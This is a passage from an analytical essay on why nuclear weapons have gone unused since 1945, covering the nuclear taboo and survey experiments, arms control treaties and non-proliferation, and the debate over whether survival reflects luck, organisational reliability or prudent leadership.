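No single explanation fits all three wars. Eisenhower and Dulles thought about the bomb much as Paul would expect, at least on reputation, but Tannenwald sees little concern in the Korean records about setting a precedent by showing that nuclear weapons were usable. The Johnson-era papers fit a taboo better. The bomb's lack of military usefulness explains a good deal in the Gulf, but it cannot explain why Eisenhower, who did see a use for the bomb, complained that opinion stood in his way.

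Paul's account and Tannenwald's also overlap more than they seem to. A nuclear strike damages a country's reputation only if other people object to it more than to conventional bombing that kills as many. Even if leaders act purely out of self-interest, they are weighing how people who sincerely hold the norm would react.

### What Americans say they would support

The archives contain the views of a few dozen officials. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested how widely the public shares the norm by presenting Americans with a hypothetical strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria and varying how much better a nuclear strike would work than a conventional one. Support for using nuclear weapons rose sharply as that advantage grew. Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms* puts support at 55.7% in the second version of the scenario and 77.2% in the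 third.

In another version, the nuclear strike was twice as likely as a conventional attack to destroy the laboratory but would probably kill 25,000 Syrian civilians instead of 100. 39% of respondents still preferred the nuclear strike, and 52% said they would approve if they learned of it afterwards. Press and colleagues found that people who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo.

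Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated the choice of 1945 by asking respondents whether to continue a ground invasion of Iran that would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers or bomb an Iranian city and kill an estimated 100,000 civilians. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 56% preferred the bombing when it was nuclear, and 67% of a separate group preferred it when it was conventional and equally deadly. In another version, where the nuclear strike would kill two million civilians, almost half still preferred it and 59% would approve if the president ordered it, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that this was the study's most shocking finding.

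With the death toll held at 100,000, the 11-point gap between 56% and 67% is a rough measure of the aversion to nuclear weapons themselves, which is real but small. More surprisingly, majorities accepted the deliberate killing of civilians by either method.

*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025) recounts later studies that supported parts of this picture and qualified others. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel, although support for nuclear use fell as civilian deaths rose, and people preferred conventional weapons when all else was equal. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with added questions about ethics and international law, and concluded that norms against targeting civilians significantly affect American opinion. In other experiments, support dropped when respondents learned about the disadvantages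 of using nuclear weapons.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a set of experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, offers a psychological explanation for some of the support for nuclear strikes. One cause is "psychic numbing", in which people's concern fails to keep pace with the number of victims. Another is side-by-side comparison, which changes how people weigh two options. Even opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept a strike as the projected number of American military deaths rose. The format of the question partly determines how many people express support, so it is risky to read any one percentage as a settled moral view. The effect is hardly reassuring, though, because advisers in a real war might well present a president with the same comparison.

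### Whether a survey can test a norm held by leaders

Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, fairly object that the invented scenarios in these experiments lack real political stakes and context. They built their own experiment around Donald Trump's actual statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Sagan and Valentino have changed their approach too. Their 2025 study set hawkish and dovish arguments against each other, as a public debate would, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, their research centre at Stanford.

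A deeper problem is that a survey has to offer people the nuclear option. Much of the taboo's supposed effect in Vietnam and the Gulf came before officials had such a choice, when they declined to study a strike or refused to discuss it. Someone who picks the nuclear option from a list of two might never have proposed it. Respondents also get fixed estimates of deaths and the chance of success that no president could rely on, and they don't have to face allied governments afterwards.

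The surveys still weaken the claim that domestic opinion restrains presidents. Tannenwald argues that the taboo worked through domestic opinion, world opinion and leaders' own convictions, and she writes that Americans had turned against first use by 1954. They may have opposed it in principle, but the experiments suggest that many would accept it to save American soldiers. A president with Nixon's outlook who knew this would have less to fear from the American public than Nixon did. Restraint would then depend more on foreign governments and on the president's own scruples.

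Evidence about officials is thinner. Reid Pauly studied Cold War wargames played by the policy elite. Goddard and Larkin report that he found players worried about both retaliation and getting a reputation as warmongers. The published archives are also mostly American, and much less is known about why Soviet leaders did not use nuclear weapons in Afghanistan. Tannenwald admits that an open democracy may be an easy case for a theory about norms, and that countries such as Israel and Pakistan may respect the taboo only because others hold it.

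### Design, accident and signs of decay

If the taboo did help, it is a mixed example of design. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, credits its rise largely to a worldwide movement against nuclear weapons, together with non-nuclear states and the United Nations. They worked deliberately for decades to establish it. The American government opposed them because a ban on use would have undercut its defence plans. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, still expected the whole world to accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get them.

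Campaigners wanted people to condemn nuclear weapons themselves, however they were used. The rival view, common among soldiers, was that a weapon is morally neutral and only its use can be right or wrong. If that view had prevailed, dropping a small nuclear bomb on troops in a desert might now seem acceptable. Resolutions and treaties gradually strengthened the campaigners' position but never produced a general legal ban that the nuclear powers accepted. In 1996 the World Court found nuclear use "generally" unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

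The campaigners also needed time, and they did not control whether they got it. Their norm was still weak in the early 1950s, when a successful strike in Korea could have made the bomb look like an ordinary weapon. Truman's revulsion helped prevent one, as did a shortage of bombs early in the war and China's acceptance of an armistice at the end. Even Soviet propaganda may have strengthened the norm, since Dulles blamed Moscow for setting nuclear weapons apart from all others. The taboo therefore came partly from deliberate work and partly from events that could easily have gone otherwise.

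A norm with that history could also weaken. By Tannenwald's standard, the sign would be a shift in the burden of proof from officials who propose nuclear use to those who oppose it. American nuclear threats had become vaguer by 1991, so Vladimir Putin's repeated warnings since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine look like a step back. They do not show that horror of the bomb has gone, though, because such threats rely on it.

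New weapons may be a better test. Goddard and Larkin examine precise, low-yield nuclear weapons, which their supporters say could hit a military target while sparing civilians. People who object to nuclear weapons as such should oppose using these too, but people who object mainly to killing civilians would have much less reason to. Goddard and Larkin think that the outcome will depend on argument, and that a government could even use the norm of protecting civilians to justify a "discriminate" nuclear strike. Cohen offered weapons of this kind in 1965, and his audience rejected them unanimously. If a similar audience began asking about yields and targets, that would be a clear sign that the taboo had weakened.

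## The case for treaties, hotlines and other agreements

Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, worked on nuclear diplomacy for much of his life. In *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), he accepts that nuclear weapons helped prevent major wars between the countries that have them. But he argues that deterrence cannot explain the whole record, because it has failed before. He gives part of the credit to diplomats, who ended nuclear testing in the atmosphere, reduced the superpowers' arsenals and for some years provided the main channel of communication between Washington and Moscow. He describes diplomacy and deterrence as "an awkward, uncomfortable partnership" that achieved more than anyone had a right to expect.

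His argument is most persuasive for wars that neither side wants. Fear of retaliation gives leaders a strong reason to avoid war, but it doesn't help them work out whether an approaching fleet is about to attack.

### The hotline and the rules at sea

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev broadcast his final offer on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, so that a slow or garbled message would not lead to an inadvertent war.

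Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Without the message, Moscow might have thought the United States was joining the war. The hotline worked as intended, although Soviet leaders would probably have waited for more information anyway.

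A hotline works only if leaders have time and want to explain themselves. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Leonid Brezhnev warned that Soviet forces might intervene, and Washington put its own forces on alert around the world in response. A hotline also does little about a false warning of missile attack, because a president would have to decide before an exchange of written messages could settle the matter.

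The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement addressed another way war could start by accident. American and Soviet crews had spent years harassing each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. A captain might have mistaken one of these encounters for an attack and opened fire. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other and banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

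Serious incidents became less common, and in October 1973 two large fleets shadowed each other in the eastern Mediterranean without a clash. This is fairly good evidence that the agreement changed how crews behaved, but weaker evidence that it prevented a war, since none of the earlier collisions had started one. The rules could not stop deliberate collisions, such as when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. The agreement also did not cover submerged submarines, whose loss in a conventional war is one of Posen's main worries about escalation.

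### Limits on missile defence and launchers

A country with good missile defences might hope to destroy most of an enemy's missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest. In Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at Longview Philanthropy, says the rival usually responds by building more missiles to be sure that some will get through. To prevent this, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted each superpower to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. A companion agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

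Neither country built a nationwide defence while the treaty lasted, but neither knew how to build one that worked. The United States shut down its only site in 1976, within months of finishing it. What happened after the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 is better evidence for Robichaud's point. Russia developed weapons meant to get past American defences, and in 2018 Putin said the withdrawal was the reason, though he may have wanted them anyway.

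The freeze on launchers did much less. It still let both countries put several warheads on each missile, and they did, so the world's arsenals kept growing until 1986. Missiles with many warheads also make striking first more tempting, because one such missile can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty more obviously reduced the danger. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including some whose short flights would have left leaders very little time to judge whether a warning was real.

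### What inspectors can find

Governments that cannot see an enemy's weapons tend to assume the worst. In the late 1950s American politicians feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead. Spying removed that fear without any agreement, but later treaties made monitoring more dependable. In their 1972 arms control agreements, the two countries promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors visited missile sites. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

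Checking that a country has no secret bomb programme is harder. Robichaud explains in Asterisk that under a basic agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a government declares which sites and materials inspectors may check. In the 1990s the agency learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. The agency then drew up stricter rules, but they apply only in the roughly 140 states that have accepted them. Robichaud thinks a careful, patient cheat would probably still succeed.

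### Why so few countries built the bomb

The spread of nuclear weapons is the clearest test of diplomacy, because officials wrote down what they expected. Nine states have the bomb today, whereas in March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. He drew on a secret study in which Robert McNamara expected eight more states to have the bomb by about 1973, and many others soon afterwards as it became cheaper.

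McNamara's list was more accurate than Kennedy's total. According to Asterisk, he named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them built a bomb or tested a nuclear device, though not all by 1973, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. His larger mistake was expecting many other countries to follow quickly. The CIA made the same mistake after India's first test in 1974, when it listed ten more states with the potential and incentive to build the bomb. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa went on to build one.

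Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that could in principle fight each other, while 25 would form 300. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but more governments could misread warnings and more stockpiles would need guarding. Anyone who takes Sagan's worries about military organisations seriously has good reason to count the small number of nuclear states as a success, though Waltz, who welcomed a slow spread of the bomb, would not have done so.

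Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection. The existing nuclear powers promised not to share the technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out, as did several countries with weapons programmes. Governments added most of the real obstacles after India's test, when exporters agreed on a list of equipment to sell only under inspection and the IAEA hired more staff.

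The Non-Proliferation Treaty seems more effective than it was if we look only at its members, because countries that wanted the bomb could stay out. India and Pakistan never joined, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons. North Korea is the only member that went on to build a bomb, and it announced its withdrawal first. The treaty may have held back nearly all the others, but many of them never wanted the bomb.

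Alliances and pressure explain some of the hardest cases better than the treaty does. South Korea and Taiwan both pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s although they had signed the treaty. They depended on the United States for protection and stopped largely because it insisted. The Soviet Union kept its own allies from building the bomb. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud judges that sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments but have probably discouraged others from trying.

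Alliances do not explain the restraint of unallied countries such as Sweden and Switzerland. Robichaud thinks a norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or pressure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped spread that norm, as did regional agreements such as the one that made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone. A country that joined could show its neighbours that it wasn't building a bomb, which gave them less reason to build their own.

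### A fortunate property of uranium

The physics of uranium also helped negotiators. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a bomb normally needs more than 90%. Enrichment usually takes thousands of centrifuges, in plants that are expensive and fairly easy to spot. Inspectors can measure the enrichment level, so governments can agree on a numerical limit that separates fuel from bomb material. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set the limit at 3.67%.

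Uranium must be processed before it can be used in a bomb. C.K. (2025), in *Governability-By-Design*, calls this a "happy accident", because the scientists who built the first bombs probably did not foresee how useful it would be for control. If uranium had come out of the ground ready for use in a bomb, inspectors would have had to watch every mine.

However, turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes much less work than making the fuel. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Removing 844 of the others leaves 156 atoms, enriched to 4.5%, which is reactor fuel. Removing only 148 more leaves 8, enriched to about 90%, which is bomb material. In a real plant, which loses some uranium-235 in the waste, reaching 4.5% takes roughly three-quarters of the total effort. A country that enriches its own fuel has therefore done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb without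 breaking the treaty.

The argument is weaker for plutonium, because ordinary reactors produce it as they run. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Separating plutonium from spent fuel takes a special plant, though, so inspectors still have a facility to check.

C.K., who is mainly interested in what the case implies for AI and biotechnology, admits to having no idea whether this property did much to prevent nuclear war, and thinks governments might have found another basis for control. Controls were weak before 1974 even though uranium had the same property then, so governments still had to make use of it. They also need access to nuclear sites. Inspectors have been unable to check Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to the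 Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

### Whether agreements caused the calm or followed it

The Korean War and the worst crises over Berlin and Cuba all came before the hotline, so these agreements cannot explain how the world survived its first 18 years with the bomb. They also did not prevent the war scare of 1983, even though the hotline, the limits on missile defence and the Non-Proliferation Treaty were in place by then.

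Agreements may also result from better relations. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them both, and they agreed to the deep arms cuts of 1987 and 1991 after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. That fear, or Gorbachev's changes, may have contributed more to the calm that followed than the agreements did.

Some agreements came when relations were bad. The superpowers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the war in Vietnam was escalating. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, about two weeks after Richard Nixon ordered the mining of the North Vietnamese ports that Soviet ships used. In both cases they cooperated on a narrow shared interest and went on competing elsewhere, so good relations are unlikely to explain the results. The case that an agreement itself lowered the danger is strongest for these two. Krepon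 concedes that even diplomacy and deterrence together cannot explain how the worst crises and accidents ended without a nuclear explosion.

### Lapsed treaties and the position in late 2026

Most of the major treaties between Washington and Moscow have now ended.

| Treaty | Main provision | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Limited missile defences | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
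| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Allowed unarmed observation flights | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| New START (2010) | Capped deployed long-range nuclear forces | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, 2026). It lost much of its value before it expired, because inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

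In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year without verification. Donald Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but on the day the treaty expired he called for a new one instead. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When a reporter asked about a temporary agreement to keep to the limits, Trump's press secretary replied "Not to my knowledge", according to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026). By December no negotiations on a successor were under way, Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

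Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) explains that China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. However, Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. This may be an opening, but the next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that formal two-way or three-way talks would begin, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

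The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, with about 190 members. In May 2026 its third consecutive review conference ended without agreement, largely because the United States and Iran disagreed over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes the conference president, Do Hung Viet, calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The treaty still binds its members, who had already gone without an agreed conference text since 2010. Iran's departure would do more damage, and by October its government was weighing whether to stay, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). If Iran left and built a bomb, it would be only the second member to do so.

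## The case that survival was luck, and its critics

Krepon could not explain every escape by diplomacy and deterrence, and some of the people who ran the nuclear forces have attributed the rest to luck. General George Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic nuclear forces in the early 1990s, said that the world had survived the Cold War by some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention, and he suspected that divine intervention had contributed the most. Butler was campaigning to abolish nuclear weapons by then, so he was not neutral. But he knew the system from the inside, and a retired commander gains little by suggesting that he was not fully in control of it.

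In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) criticizes scholars for leaving nuclear luck out of their accounts even though political and military leaders had long acknowledged it. He offers what he calls the first distinctive definition of the concept.

### Escapes that nobody arranged

For Pelopidas, an escape counts as luck if it happened independently of practices of control (such as rules, training, locks and warning systems), in spite of them, or because they failed. Suppose a radar fault produces a false warning, and nobody believes it because it happens to come during a friendly summit. That escape is independent of control, because nobody's precautions produced the good timing. Now suppose a government puts its bombers on alert to discourage an attack, the alert frightens the enemy into preparing to strike first, and a storm delays the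 strike until tempers have cooled. War is avoided in spite of control, because the alert raised the danger. Finally, suppose someone sends a launch order by mistake and a broken radio keeps it from reaching the crew. That escape happens because control failed, since a working radio would have led to a launch.

Pelopidas considers luck only part of the explanation. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, quotes him as saying that the world has avoided unwanted explosions not through the perfect success of deterrence "but also thanks to luck".

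### Overconfidence among survivors

Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that people trust too much in their ability to control nuclear crises and have failed to learn from past ones. He thinks this is partly because scholars can study only a world that survived. Every nuclear crisis they examine ended without a nuclear war, so it is easy to credit the leaders' actions even when luck may have prevented one.

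The 2017 article uses unpublished sources to examine how France experienced the Cuban Missile Crisis and interpreted it afterwards. Pelopidas chose France because some of the causes of overconfidence are acute there. He also challenges the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically produce a fear that deters. If he is right, this is a problem for Waltz, whose theory depends on leaders recognising that war would ruin them. But France is a limited test of that theory. Its leaders did not have to decide whether to fight over Cuba, so their reactions cannot show what restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev.

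The charge of bias is a good reason to distrust a scholar who infers safety from survival alone. It doesn't show that the danger was great, because scholars in a very safe world would also see only peaceful outcomes. Estimating the danger requires studying how well precautions worked inside the organisations that handled the weapons.

### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such organisations after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping, but a light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was small, and the operators' mistake made sense given what they could see. Perrow wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators"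 (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

Perrow's normal accident theory rests on two properties of systems, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex, in his sense, when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow contrasts this with an assembly line, where a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with something elsewhere. A system is tightly coupled when one event leads rapidly to the next, with little slack for anyone to intervene. His chart of technologies places nuclear weapons accidents close to nuclear plants, among the systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He calls accidents in such systems "normal" because the system's structure makes them likely sooner or later, even if they are rare.

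A rival group of researchers studied organisations that run dangerous operations with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Sagan summarises their high reliability theory as the view that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". According to the theory, leaders have to put safety first and keep saying so. The organisation needs backups, constant training, and staff on the spot with the authority to act, and it has to learn from its mistakes.

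The theories disagree on several points that a historian can check.

| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents | Good design and management can prevent them | Complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually produce them |
| Safety as a goal | Leaders put it first | It competes with readiness, cost and careers |
| Backups | They make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | They add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk-taking |
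| Authority | People closest to the danger should have it | Complexity calls for local judgement, but tight coupling calls for central control |
| Past mistakes | Organisations learn from them | Blame and poor reporting get in the way |

The least intuitive claim is that adding backups can make a system more dangerous. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, and that on any flight each engine has a 1% chance of stopping quietly and a 0.1% chance of exploding and destroying the aircraft. With one engine, the chance of losing the aircraft is 1.1%. A second engine cuts this to about 0.21%, because a quiet stop now brings the aircraft down only if both engines stop. But a third engine raises it to about 0.30%, because it adds almost no protection against quiet stops and could itself explode.

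Sagan (2004) warns in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security. An extra guard may be working with thieves, and each guard may pay less attention because others are also watching.

### What Sagan looked for in the American records

Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), used American nuclear weapons to test the two theories against each other. He chose a hard case for normal accident theory, one where high reliability theory should have applied if it applied anywhere. There had never been an accidental nuclear war or detonation, and presidents and generals dreaded both. The armed forces had plenty of money for backups and could discipline and isolate their staff more than any power company could.

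The absence of accidental nuclear explosions could not settle the question, so Sagan searched formerly classified archives, requested documents under the Freedom of Information Act and interviewed people who had been involved. He checked whether the conditions that high reliability theorists describe were present and whether they had made the weapons safer. His cases included the alert of October 1962, a bomber crash in 1968, the alert of October 1973 and false warnings of attack in 1979 and 1980.

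The 1968 crash near Thule, Greenland, is the clearest example of a backup creating a danger of its own. Thule had a large radar for detecting Soviet missiles. The air force kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or it had merely broken down. On 21 January, a fire broke out on the bomber, which was carrying four hydrogen bombs, and it crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, much as it would in a real attack. A nuclear explosion in the crash would have looked even more like an attack. Planners had apparently not considered that the bomber could cause a false alarm.

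Sagan found a series of such close calls that were missing from earlier accounts of American nuclear safety. He concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better, that hidden faults probably remained and that the risk of a serious accident was unacceptably high. His evidence on learning is especially damaging to the other theory. Officers had reasons to play down incidents on their watch, and an organisation that records a near miss as proof that its safeguards worked will not search thoroughly for the fault.

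The lack of any actual catastrophe is still some evidence for high reliability theory. Its defenders can say that the organisations caught their mistakes in time, roughly as the theory predicts. Perrow's theory is also difficult to refute, because it sets no date by which the accident must happen. Sagan's research shows convincingly that American nuclear forces worked less well than their commanders believed. It is weaker evidence about how likely a disaster was, because searching archives for failures gives little idea of how many hazardous operations went smoothly.

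Engineers have criticised both theories. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that the lessons of high reliability research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. A carrier crew lands aircraft every day and learns of its mistakes at once, but nobody has ever practised a real nuclear war. Leveson is, however, more confident than Perrow that better engineering and management can make dangerous systems safer. Perrow's own chapter gives this some support, noting that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once planners introduced separation rules and narrow routes. Storing warheads away from their launchers also loosens coupling, and Kristensen and Korda believe China does this with most of its warheads. Launch on warning tightens coupling by removing much of the time in which someone could notice an error.

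### Thirteen cases of near use

Sagan's study covered one country, mostly during the Cold War. A broader report, *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), described 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002. Pelopidas co-wrote it for the London research institute Chatham House. Six of the incidents involved the Soviet Union or Russia and four the United States, counting a 1983 war scare for both. One involved Britain, one Israel, and two India and Pakistan. Escalating conflict at least partly caused five of the incidents. In four others, a warning system or its operators mistook something harmless for an actual or possible attack.

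Lewis and colleagues wanted cases in which misjudgement or misperception led someone to consider using nuclear weapons and come close to doing so. They therefore left out weapons accidents, such as the Thule crash, and the Berlin crisis of 1961, because the evidence suggested that deliberate strategic hedging had driven the escalation in Berlin. They also left out Dien Bien Phu in 1954, when the United States may have considered giving nuclear weapons to the besieged French forces.

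*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report, concluded that the probability of inadvertent nuclear use was higher than people had widely assumed. It judged the overall risk to be high because the consequences would be so serious. It credited several escapes to individuals who used their own judgement, often in breach of protocol or political guidance. It also pointed to carelessness after the Cold War, such as an August 2007 flight in which an American B-52 carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles between two bases, apparently without the crew's knowledge.

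The 13 cases show that serious mistakes happened in several countries and for different reasons. They are much less useful for estimating how often individuals prevented disaster, because Lewis and colleagues chose cases with human judgement in mind. A study of every false alarm might find that most ended when someone followed the rules. The report also gives no figure for the probability of nuclear use, so its finding that the risk was higher than people thought depends on how low their earlier guesses were.

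### Forty-nine episodes and a judgement of prudence

In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais reaches the opposite conclusion from a longer list of 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945. He rejects the idea that the world repeatedly came close to catastrophe and that luck prevented it. In his judgement, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, responsible, prudent and careful. He argues that even the closest incidents were some distance from nuclear use, and that others were very far from it.

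A false alarm can lead to war only if someone believes it, passes it on and persuades a leader to act before other evidence contradicts it. Leaders have also been reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when they had time to think and little retaliation to fear, as in Korea and Vietnam. A president who would not approve a planned strike for military advantage seems unlikely to order a much larger one because of a doubtful radar signal, though he might if he thought he would lose his own missiles by waiting.

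The variety of the episodes also supports Tertrais's case, since they involved different governments, technologies and individuals over several decades. Krepon, on Arms Control Wonk, wonders whether so many harmless accidents can all have been luck. That would be unlikely if the odds were bad every time. If each of Tertrais's 49 episodes had carried an independent 10% chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through them all would have been about 0.6%. At 1% each, it would have been about 61%. Pelopidas would object that survivors would see a clean record whatever the odds. But the calculation makes it hard to believe that every episode came as close to disaster as the most dramatic accounts suggest, though a few could still have been very dangerous.

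Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also sceptical of nuclear alarm. He notes that eight more countries have built the bomb since 1945 and the world has had innumerable crises, yet there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962. His argument and Tertrais's are more persuasive about leaders' decisions than about accidents, since a prudent president could not have put out the fire on the bomber near Thule.

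### Whether a careful officer is part of the design

Tertrais and Chatham House reach different conclusions, but both find that people usually behaved cautiously when it mattered. Chatham House considers this lucky when the person had to break the rules to do it, while Tertrais argues that this caution explains survival without luck.

Tertrais and Pelopidas disagree partly because they use "luck" in different senses. Tertrais mainly judges how close each incident came to nuclear use, while Pelopidas asks whether anyone's control prevented it. Both could be right about the same event. Suppose nine of the ten duty officers at a warning centre would dismiss a particular false alarm against instructions. Disaster was then fairly unlikely, even though the official procedure did not prevent it.

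Whether such caution counts as design depends on where it came from. If an armed force chooses steady people, teaches them how sensors fail and expects them to question implausible warnings, the system deserves credit for their good judgement, even if the manual never mentions it. It is harder to credit the system if commanders trained officers to obey without question and one of them happened to be stubborn. The government's response afterwards is useful evidence. His caution becomes part of the design, at least for next time, if the government promotes him and rewrites the procedure, but not if it reprimands him and keeps the old rule.

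Caution may also depend on political tension. Later work by Chatham House compares the Soviet false alarm and NATO exercise of 1983 with a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, partly to see how the security environment affects nuclear decisions. If the same officer would dismiss a warning in a quiet year and believe it in a tense one, then the outcome depends heavily on when the equipment happens to fail, which nobody controls.

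Lucky escapes can lead to better control. In *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos (2026) studies the two incidents of 1983 and argues that surviving through nuclear luck can make decision-makers more cautious. This is more hopeful than Sagan's account of how military organisations learn. Both can be true, because a frightened president may change policy while the units that made the mistake carry on much as before. However, two incidents from a single year are a narrow basis for a general rule.

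### Missing records

Lewis and colleagues warn that their cases may be only a small share of those that occurred. Governments classify documents to protect military secrets and perhaps to avoid embarrassment, and officials who made mistakes have little reason to discuss them. The United States and Britain have released more than most, which can make them look more accident-prone than countries that release almost nothing. None of the 13 cases is Chinese, French or North Korean. Some imbalance is likely because the superpowers had most of the weapons and kept many of them on alert, but it would be surprising if the other nuclear states had never had a serious scare.

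The gaps weaken Tertrais's argument more than they weaken the claim that dangerous mistakes have happened, which a handful of well-documented cases is enough to prove. To show that the people in charge were nearly always prudent, he needs a fairly complete sample, or at least one from which governments have not removed the reckless decisions they would most like to hide.

New documents can also make the past look less dangerous. Popular accounts often exaggerate how close an accident came to a nuclear explosion, while official accounts tend to play down the danger. An early report may describe an alarm but omit the checks that quickly showed it was false. Historians who have seen more of the files now disagree about how dangerous the 1983 exercise was. Secrecy is therefore a reason to be less certain about the danger, but not to assume that the missing files contain only near disasters.

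### Who has to prove what

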